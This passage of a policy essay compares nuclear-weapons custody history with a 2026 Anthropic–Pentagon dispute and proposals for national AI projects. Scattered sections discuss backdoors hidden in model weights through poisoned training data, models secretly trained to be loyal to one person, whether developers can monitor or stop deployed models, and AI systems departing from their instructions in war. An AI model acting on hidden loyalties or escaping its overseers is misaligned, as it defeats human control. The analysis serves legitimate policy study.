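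OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon at about the same time. Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater" in a memo to his staff, according to a press report quoted in Lin's order. He ran a competitor that had just lost a customer, so the memo is weak evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. But Hegseth's January policy covered every AI contract, so OpenAI presumably had to accept "any lawful use" along with whatever safeguards it negotiated.

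Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had just called Anthropic an unacceptable threat in a memorandum, emailed Amodei about their latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth had made the designation under two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April, while the United States was fighting Iran, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to do the same. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the court weighing financial harm to one company against "judicial management" of how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

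The final rulings also went in opposite directions. On 27 August Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that both rulings can stand because the laws define the risk differently.

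| | Defense procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can create the risk? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Is the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2–1 |
| Position in November 2026 | Permanent injunction against the designation | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

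Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's opinion. The act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product, and he reasoned that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) quotes him as accepting that the company had "noble intentions", but these made no difference under the act. He disagreed with Lin on free speech and found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

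Katsas relied partly on two incidents. In the first, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. The second concerned an overseas operation, which press reports in the court record identify as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the evidence showed that Anthropic had said an operation would violate its terms.

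Lin's order makes the second incident look much less serious. An unnamed Anthropic executive made a comment to a software vendor, and the record does not show whether he was questioning the operation's legality, its morality or Claude's ability to do the work. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. If Lin is right, the comment was more a careless remark than an attempt to interfere. Still, a commander who heard about it secondhand might reasonably have wondered whether the software would work the next time.

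Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now agree to the secretary's demands or risk "being designated a national security threat". She thought Congress meant the law for sabotage by foreign adversaries, not for an American company that openly builds limits into its product.

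On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive branch since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November.

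That day Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said the company's terms forbade battlefield management and weapons development. That description does not match the court record. Lin found that Anthropic had insisted on only two restrictions, and RedState's account of the D.C. Circuit ruling lists weapons development among the uses the company allowed. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary commercial terms.

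### The filing that said there was no "kill switch"

The Pentagon's original case depended on the fear that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a war. In a memorandum of 2 March, Michael warned that the company might disable the model or change its behavior during an operation. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the D.C. Circuit asked both sides in April whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivery.

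Anthropic replied that once the Pentagon had deployed a model, the company could not see how the Pentagon was using it, could not control it, and had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* reported. Lin's order describes the process in more detail:

1. Anthropic gives the finished model to the Pentagon or to a main contractor.
2. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test it with prompts that imitate real work. Anthropic answers their questions but does not run or supervise the tests.
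3. Once in use, the model stays as it is. Anthropic cannot read the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
4. To change anything, Anthropic has to train a new model, which goes through the same tests before it replaces the old one.

Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. In the commercial version, Anthropic's safeguards can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes intervene.

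The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The D.C. Circuit still ruled for the government, because Anthropic trains the model before deployment and could in theory supply updates. Judge Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defense system that relied on Claude might "fail to engage".

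On largely the same facts, Lin wrote that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Both judges have a point. Trained refusals go with every copy a developer hands over. But the developer cannot add new ones to a copy already on a classified network, and would not know if the customer got around the old ones.

The Pentagon and its contractors effectively had custody of a working copy of Claude, while Anthropic kept the original. According to Freedom Bunker, CNBC reported that the military used Anthropic's models to support operations against Iran even after its talks with Anthropic had collapsed. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and never threatened to cut it off, so the episode does not show what would happen if a developer tried to do so. But if the April filing is accurate, Anthropic could only have withheld future models.

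The filing also exposes a weakness in Anthropic's position. The company risked billions of dollars in revenue to keep two restrictions it could not check. If the Pentagon had signed the contract and then used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak. The restrictions were much weaker than the "veto power" that Hegseth described, but they still had some value, because most officials try to follow their contracts and an uneasy employee can cite a written ban.

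The Pentagon had Claude and could run and test it, but no set of tests covers everything a model might do in battle. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. This is a fair worry about any large AI model, and in the California case the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind. Buying from OpenAI instead would therefore not remove the danger that a model refuses or fails at a critical moment, although a supplier that accepts every lawful use has less reason to train its model to refuse.

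### Does "civilian control" support either side?

Trump and Hegseth both argued that elected leaders should run the armed forces. Trump wrote that the commander in chief and his appointees should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute, which backed the government in the D.C. case, makes the same argument more carefully in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. It argues that decisions about war belong with officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

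The Pentagon also denied wanting to do what Anthropic feared. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. If he was right, the two restrictions would have blocked little that the Pentagon wanted to do at the time, so it was mainly objecting to a company's power to impose them.

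Parnell's statement raises a question for Anthropic too, because if mass surveillance is already illegal, a contract limited to lawful uses already excludes it. Anthropic answered that the law is out of date, so an agency could use AI in ways that are legal only because Congress never imagined them. This is plausible, so the two sides could agree on the word "lawful" and still disagree about what the Pentagon might do.

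Civilian control does support the Pentagon on one point, that a supplier should not be able to halt an operation the government has lawfully ordered. Amodei accepted this when he wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". The best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations comes from Michael, who told the court that at a meeting on 4 December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the bans. That would be a terrible way to run a battle, but it was an offer to relax a restriction, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

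Beyond this, the principle of civilian control does not help the Pentagon much. No general was defying the president, and civilian control does not oblige a company to sell its product for every purpose. Hegseth had said that he had many other vendors, and Lin agreed that he was free to use them. Michael justified going further by arguing that the Pentagon's suppliers make weapons, so a product they cannot use for that work is a risk to the supply chain. That is a good reason not to buy the product but a weaker reason to call the company a security threat, especially while other parts of the government were adopting its newest model, Mythos. By April the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it.

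Anthropic cannot claim the principle either. Its executives are civilians, but nobody elected them, and the president and Senate did not approve them as they did the AEC's commissioners. If being civilian entitled a company to decide which military uses are acceptable, a company with much worse judgment would have the same right. Anthropic has a stronger case when it argues that Claude cannot yet do certain jobs safely, because it has tested the model more than anyone else. A government can overrule that advice but would be foolish to ignore it.

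Congress also shares political control of the armed forces, and it could pass rules on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance that bind both the Pentagon and its suppliers. Without such rules, "any lawful use" means whatever the executive branch's lawyers believe existing law permits, until a court rules otherwise. Someone outside the government would struggle to win such a ruling over a classified program. Anthropic's contract terms were a poor substitute for legislation, but they would have applied until Congress acted.

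### What the White House and the Energy Department have taken on

Four days after losing in the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic joined Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI in signing a White House accord with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and cannot be enforced in court. The companies are expected to supervise themselves better, but they keep custody of their model weights.

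On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows a 29 September executive order directing agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to describe the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend federal action. It will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could use its existing powers to respond better.

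The force is a committee that coordinates other agencies. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* notes that the administration is not presenting it as a regulator, and the announcement does not put it in charge of any company's models. Its leading members include the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic, is also a member and will help recommend the government's role in AI.

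The Energy Department has the most direct experience of any civilian agency in running frontier models on its own machines, including OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos. In November 2025 Trump ordered it to build a shared AI platform for scientific research under a program called the Genesis Mission. But the department has no general responsibility for guarding the companies' model weights or approving the models' military use.

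The department is not independent of the president either. After his order of 27 February, its nuclear weapons branch told its teams to pause any work that used Anthropic's model, Claude, and sent the company stop-work orders. The Treasury, the State Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also moved within days to stop using Claude. A civilian agency that held a decisive AI system under the same president would probably have obeyed him just as quickly.

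## What the nuclear record predicts for a decisive AI

By 1962 the AEC had lost most of its bombs, and American presidents relied on orders and coded locks to control the armed forces that held them. Similar pressures might act on an AI system that could decide a war. The history suggests four predictions:

- The need to be ready quickly moves possession to the armed forces.
- A civilian custodian that depends on military staff loses real control before it loses legal title.
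- The authority to order use gathers in the chief executive, whoever has possession.
- Technical locks replace separate custody once weapons spread to many sites.

All four predictions are guesses from a handful of cases. Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study of early attempts at international control appears in Hatz's review, warn that lessons from this history rest on a sample of one. So each prediction is only as good as the reasons for thinking the same causes would operate for AI.

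### Readiness and possession

The case for military possession rests on three premises: a state with a dangerous rival may have to act at short notice, getting the weapon from another agency takes time, and leaders would rather give up that agency's check than lose the time. By 1955, getting bombs from the Atomic Energy Commission was causing real delays, and Eisenhower gave up most of the commission's check. Chinese leaders, so far as outsiders can tell, have preferred to keep the check and accept the delay.

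A commander with an account can use an AI model on a company's servers within seconds, so he could be ready without possessing anything. This is a serious objection, but he would lose access if the network went down or the supplier closed his account. An enemy would have good reason to attack the cables and data centers first. Grogan wants governments to hold their own model weights and thinks openly published weights suit them best, because no vendor can withdraw them. This helps only if one of the published models is the decisive one.

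The armed forces will probably get their own copy of a decisive AI while the developer keeps the original. The Pentagon already has this arrangement with Claude, though probably because classified work has to run on classified networks rather than because of any urgency. The need for readiness would put a decisive system in military hands only if commanders expected to need it when they couldn't count on the connection or the supplier. The prediction would look wrong if they went through a serious crisis using a company's servers and never asked for a copy.

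### Dependence and control

The AEC's eleven employees at Site Baker depended on the military for almost everything, yet the agency kept title to some weapons until 1967. A custodian without enough staff borrows people from the organization it is supposed to restrain, and they learn the work instead of the custodian's own employees. After some years, the custodian can withhold a weapon only if the people who want it cooperate, and eventually an official looking for savings notices that the custodian adds very little.

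A small group can keep real control if it holds one essential part, as the AEC did with the bombs' nuclear capsules in 1950. This works only while the group keeps the part itself, and the AEC later let bomber base commanders act as its custodians. A small AI agency that kept only the decryption keys might do better if it never let the system's users manage the keys for it.

An AI agency would probably borrow engineers from the developer, because the armed forces have few people who could retrain a frontier model. The company would then have real control. This prediction would be wrong if an agency's own staff ran and tested a decisive model for several years, and the agency refused a request from the armed forces and successfully enforced its refusal.

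A developer could become dependent in the same way. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND Corporation finding that stopping a determined state from stealing model weights may be impossible without government help. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a partly redacted report based largely on interviews, recommends that the National Security Agency work directly with every frontier lab on security. One of its sources, a former OpenAI researcher, described two security flaws at the company. One could give access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee take weights out unnoticed. He said the company left both unfixed for months, and he did not know whether it ever fixed them.

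This is one unnamed person's account, but it fits RAND's conclusion. If government guards, networks and clearances came to protect a company's model, the company would be in the position the AEC was in at Site Baker. It would own the model, but the state would control access to it.

### Who orders use

Using a decisive weapon can start or end a war. A legislature may be too slow to make that decision, and a leader will not want a subordinate to make it for him, so one person or a very small group will claim it. Most nuclear states have this arrangement. Even in Pakistan, where the army holds the weapons, the prime minister chairs the body authorized to order their use.

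But a bomb is used at a particular moment, so a president can easily reserve the decision to use it. An AI system might spend all day choosing targets, reading intercepted messages and probing enemy networks, and no president could approve each task. A president could still reserve a few decisions, such as whether to attack another country's nuclear forces, and write rules for the rest, much as Eisenhower did when he gave commanders advance authority to fire air defense weapons. The president's authority over AI would then consist mostly of writing the rules.

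Presidents may also be slow to claim authority over a decisive AI. Truman claimed it over nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had been destroyed. An AI system could be in military use for years before a president decides that it needs special treatment. Authority will gather at the top only if someone recognizes the decisive use before it happens. A law requiring a second official's consent would count against the prediction that the president will hold this authority alone, as would a long period in which commanders used a decisive system under ordinary orders and no president objected.

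### Locks and many copies

Kennedy turned to coded locks when American weapons were at many sites in Europe and he did not trust everyone who could reach them. Britain trusted its submarine crews and did not use such locks. So a government adopts locks only when its weapons are dispersed and it distrusts some of the people who can reach them.

A lock on an AI model may have to be added before the model is handed over. Kennedy could order locks for bombs that were already in Europe because each bomb was a single object that engineers could find and modify. If the government recalled an unlocked copy of a model to add a lock, someone might have kept a duplicate. One reply is that a copy is of little use without enough computers. *America's Superintelligence Project* argues that if an enemy stole the weights, the United States might still get better results from the same model by running it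 on more machines. That gives some protection against a thief with fewer computers, but it would not protect against a branch of the American armed forces with its own data center.

A government could guard every key to an AI and still lose control of it if the model contained an enemy's backdoor. The same report cites a former Israeli cyber operative who said the worst outcome would be an American AI "superweapon" with a Chinese or Russian backdoor hidden in its weights. An enemy could plant one by tampering with the model's training data.

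Locks will therefore replace separate custody only if they exist before copies of the model spread, and if leaders distrust someone who has a copy. This prediction would be wrong if a government gave unlocked copies to forces it did not trust and left them unlocked for years. If a developer kept the model on a few closely guarded servers, copies would never spread, and separate custody could survive.

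### Why developers might keep possession

A decisive AI would probably begin as a company's product, unlike the bombs of 1946, which the government already owned. Taking it off the market would badly hurt the company and its customers. A government that seized the weights would have an aging model unless it also got the researchers who make new ones.

Events in 2026 mostly support this view. Washington has sought influence over the AI companies without taking their models. Developers agreed under the White House accord to have outside evaluators inside their labs, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column that praises the arrangement. When TIME asked Trump whether the government would buy stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might". CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*, which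 relays the interview, reports that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5 percent, while Anthropic had held no such talks. The likely model is the government's $8.9 billion purchase of about 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, which came without a board seat. A similar stake in an AI company need not include access to its model weights.

The companies have weakened their own position by comparing AI to nuclear weapons. Takshashila Institution's *The Non-Proliferation Trap*, a commentary on Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, argues that if AI really is that powerful, an elected government has a better claim to control it than a company does. This seems right, but it supports government control in general, which could mean Congress or a civilian agency as easily as the Pentagon.

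### When the system itself decides

Conflict might move too fast for any person to make the decisions. In *IV. The Project*, an essay on government control of AI from *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts AI systems that act ten to a hundred or more times faster than people. If two such systems were attacking each other's networks, a commander who insisted on approving each move might lose before reading the first request. He would be under pressure to set limits in advance and let the system act within them.

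This would be predelegation to software. Eisenhower's commanders could at least notice when a situation did not fit their instructions, but an AI system might keep following its instructions in a case nobody had foreseen, or depart from them. The president would still have formal authority over the system's use, so the prediction about use authority could be technically correct even though no person made the actual decision.

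The systems in military use in early 2026 are some way from that. According to the Takshashila commentary, published that March, the most likely military uses of generative AI were analysis, coding, simulation and work with text, with people still deciding whom to kill. Leaders may also refuse to hand over the decision because they fear being unable to stop the system. Soviet leaders apparently rejected the automatic version of Perimeter for that reason.

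### One crisis under three arrangements

Suppose China blockades Taiwan, and American officials conclude that a company's unreleased model could disable the networks that coordinate the Chinese fleet. They think China will have something similar within months, and the president wants the model ready in a week.

| | Military contract | Civilian agency | National project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | The company has the new model; the armed forces have an older version | The agency has a copy and the keys; the company probably has the original | The project has the weights and the computers |
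| Operation | Military users and contractors on a classified network | Agency staff, or borrowed engineers if it has too few | Project staff working with military units |
| Modification | The company retrains the model and delivers it again | The company or a national laboratory, under the agency's supervision | The project's own researchers |
| Use authority | The president | The president | The president |
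| Who could slow a bad order? | The company, but only before delivery | The head of the agency, until the president replaces him or her | Officials whose approval the project's rules require |

Under a military contract, the Pentagon needs the company's consent to get the new model and has to test it. With only a week, officials would probably skip most of the tests. If the company refused to deliver the model, the president might try to compel it under the Defense Production Act, but it is uncertain whether the courts would uphold the order. Once the model was on the classified network, the company could not monitor or stop it. Only the company could retrain the model, so if a fault appeared on the fifth day, officers would have to either wait or use a system they knew was defective.

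If a civilian agency held the model, the president would order its release to the military, much as Truman did with the bombs for Guam. The agency's head could first raise doubts with the president, as Gordon Dean had wanted to do in 1951. An agency that had tested the model for months might know that it tended to attack hospitals' networks along with the fleet's, while one that relied on borrowed engineers would know only what they chose to report.

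A national project would be the quickest to find and fix faults, because its researchers could retrain the model without negotiating a contract. But the people who built the model would also judge whether it was decisive, and no rival lab would have a comparable system to check their judgment against. A project director or officer who wanted to use the model without authorization would find the weights, computers and experts in one place.

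The president decides in all three cases, but they differ in how likely he is to hear that the model isn't ready and in how many separate organizations a disloyal subordinate would need to fool. The civilian agency looks best on both counts, but only if it has good engineers of its own and began work well before the crisis, since nobody could set up such an agency in a week.

### Plans for a national project

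*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* recounts that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in its 2024 report, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. The comparison doesn't settle whether civilians or the military should have custody of AGI, because the Manhattan Project was an Army program and Congress gave its bombs to civilians within a year of the war's end.

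Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness makes the fullest case that a government AI project is coming. He expects one by 2027 or 2028. He argues that no startup can defend itself against Chinese spies, and that a chief executive should not control what may be the world's most powerful weapon. He doubts that the government must literally nationalize the labs. They might instead merge more or less voluntarily into a joint venture and work with the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and companies would develop civilian applications once the danger had passed.

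He mainly contrasts the government with private companies, and he relies on courts, laws and officers' refusal to follow illegal orders to restrain the government. But the Boeing comparison points toward military custody, because Boeing builds bombers and the Air Force keeps them. As of November 2026, the labs had not merged, but his deadline had not passed.

*America's Superintelligence Project* recommends that decisions such as whether to begin a dangerous training run require approval from several leaders, who would separately represent strategy, security and control of the AI. It also passes on a former intelligence executive's idea of an ombudsman for AI control, a technical expert who would have some authority over development and report directly to the project's leaders. The ombudsman would have more power than the AEC's custodians, who could not stop production, but can't do much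 if the project's leaders are the problem. The French gendarmes who watch over nuclear weapons, by contrast, answer to the defense minister, outside the chain of command they are watching.

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for public ownership because it regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Nationalization would take that control away from them, but the government would still have to choose between military and civilian custody.

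At the other extreme, R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) complains that every major technological revolution brings demands for central management or even government ownership, always in the name of safety, security or jobs. This is a fair warning that such demands can be habitual, but it doesn't show that they are always mistaken. Very few people, for example, would like to return nuclear weapons to private companies.

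Some proposals would involve several governments. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a plain-English draft of a treaty, though its author, Will MacAskill, calls it unfinished. Researchers at Forethought have also discussed an "Intelsat model", named after the international consortium that ran early communications satellites. Under this model, a coalition led by the United States would treat AGI as commercial infrastructure rather than a weapon. Members' votes might restrain an American president in a way that no American agency can. But if the system turned out to be decisive in war, the country with the data centers on its soil could seize them, and the other members would have little protection beyond the treaty.

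### Guarding a project against its own leaders

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is the most careful criticism of a single project. It concludes that centralizing is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but stresses how uncertain this is. With several projects, rival experts have the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. A single project would make a coup easier, because it would work more closely with the White House and fewer outsiders could discover that someone had trained its models to be secretly loyal to one person or group.

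The paper also suggests safeguards for a single project:

- Let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them.
- Require it to be open about its models' abilities and its analysis of the risks.
- Limit its integration with the rest of the government.
- Restrict its right to make money, lobby politicians or invest in the media.

It argues that these would probably not be enough, because the government could reverse them, whereas a company with rivals has to keep competing to survive. It also finds no plan that would reliably stop a powerful project from ignoring its own rules.

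Aschenbrenner draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks chief executives with private superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and notes that nobody tries to restrain the government's nuclear weapons by giving companies their own. He is right that rival private arsenals would be a terrible safeguard. But rival labs can be a useful check without weapons, as long as they have enough expertise to recognize a hidden loyalty and the freedom to report it. A government could preserve both while keeping the most dangerous model under its own guard.

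The nuclear record offers little guidance on how to stop a president from abusing a decisive AI, because the Atomic Energy Commission was never meant to restrain the president. Its custody of the weapons made it harder for an officer to act without the president's order, but it offered no protection against the president abusing them himself. A safeguard against a president has to come from people he cannot dismiss, such as judges or members of Congress, and they would need their own experts to understand what he was doing.

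### Did civilian custody mean restraint?

In 1946 supporters of civilian control feared that a military program would lead to an unthinking arms race. Wellerstein observes that civilian control did not prevent one. The stockpile, all of it built by civilians, grew from around 1,000 bombs when Eisenhower took office in 1953 to about 18,000 weapons when he left in 1961, a net gain of nearly six a day.

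The armed forces asked for the weapons and the president approved the total, so the AEC did not choose that number alone. Wellerstein thinks the AEC's weakness in the custody dispute helped reduce it to little more than a producer of bombs. Once production was its main job, the AEC had no obvious reason to want to make fewer bombs.

Civilian custody was more likely to limit the use of nuclear weapons than the number built. Wellerstein believes that the AEC saw the bomb differently from the military, and that Truman and Lilienthal were right to distrust the services' enthusiasm for it. He suspects that a more casual approach in the early years could have ended in disaster in Europe or Asia. That suspicion is plausible, but the Korean War is evidence against giving custody much of the credit. From June 1951 the Air Force had complete bombs on Guam, within reach of Korea, and did not use them,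 so Truman's authority held even where the AEC's custody had ended.

A civilian agency with a decisive AI might help to prevent a rash attack and still build stronger systems as fast as it could, especially if its purpose was to beat China. Slowing development would take a separate limit on production. The Townhall column proposes something like this, requiring developers to use at least 75 percent of their computing power to serve users, which would leave less for building their next models. The evaluators already in their labs would check compliance. The limit would be weak because a company could meet it by buying more computers, but it would at least apply to production, which the AEC's custodians had no say in.
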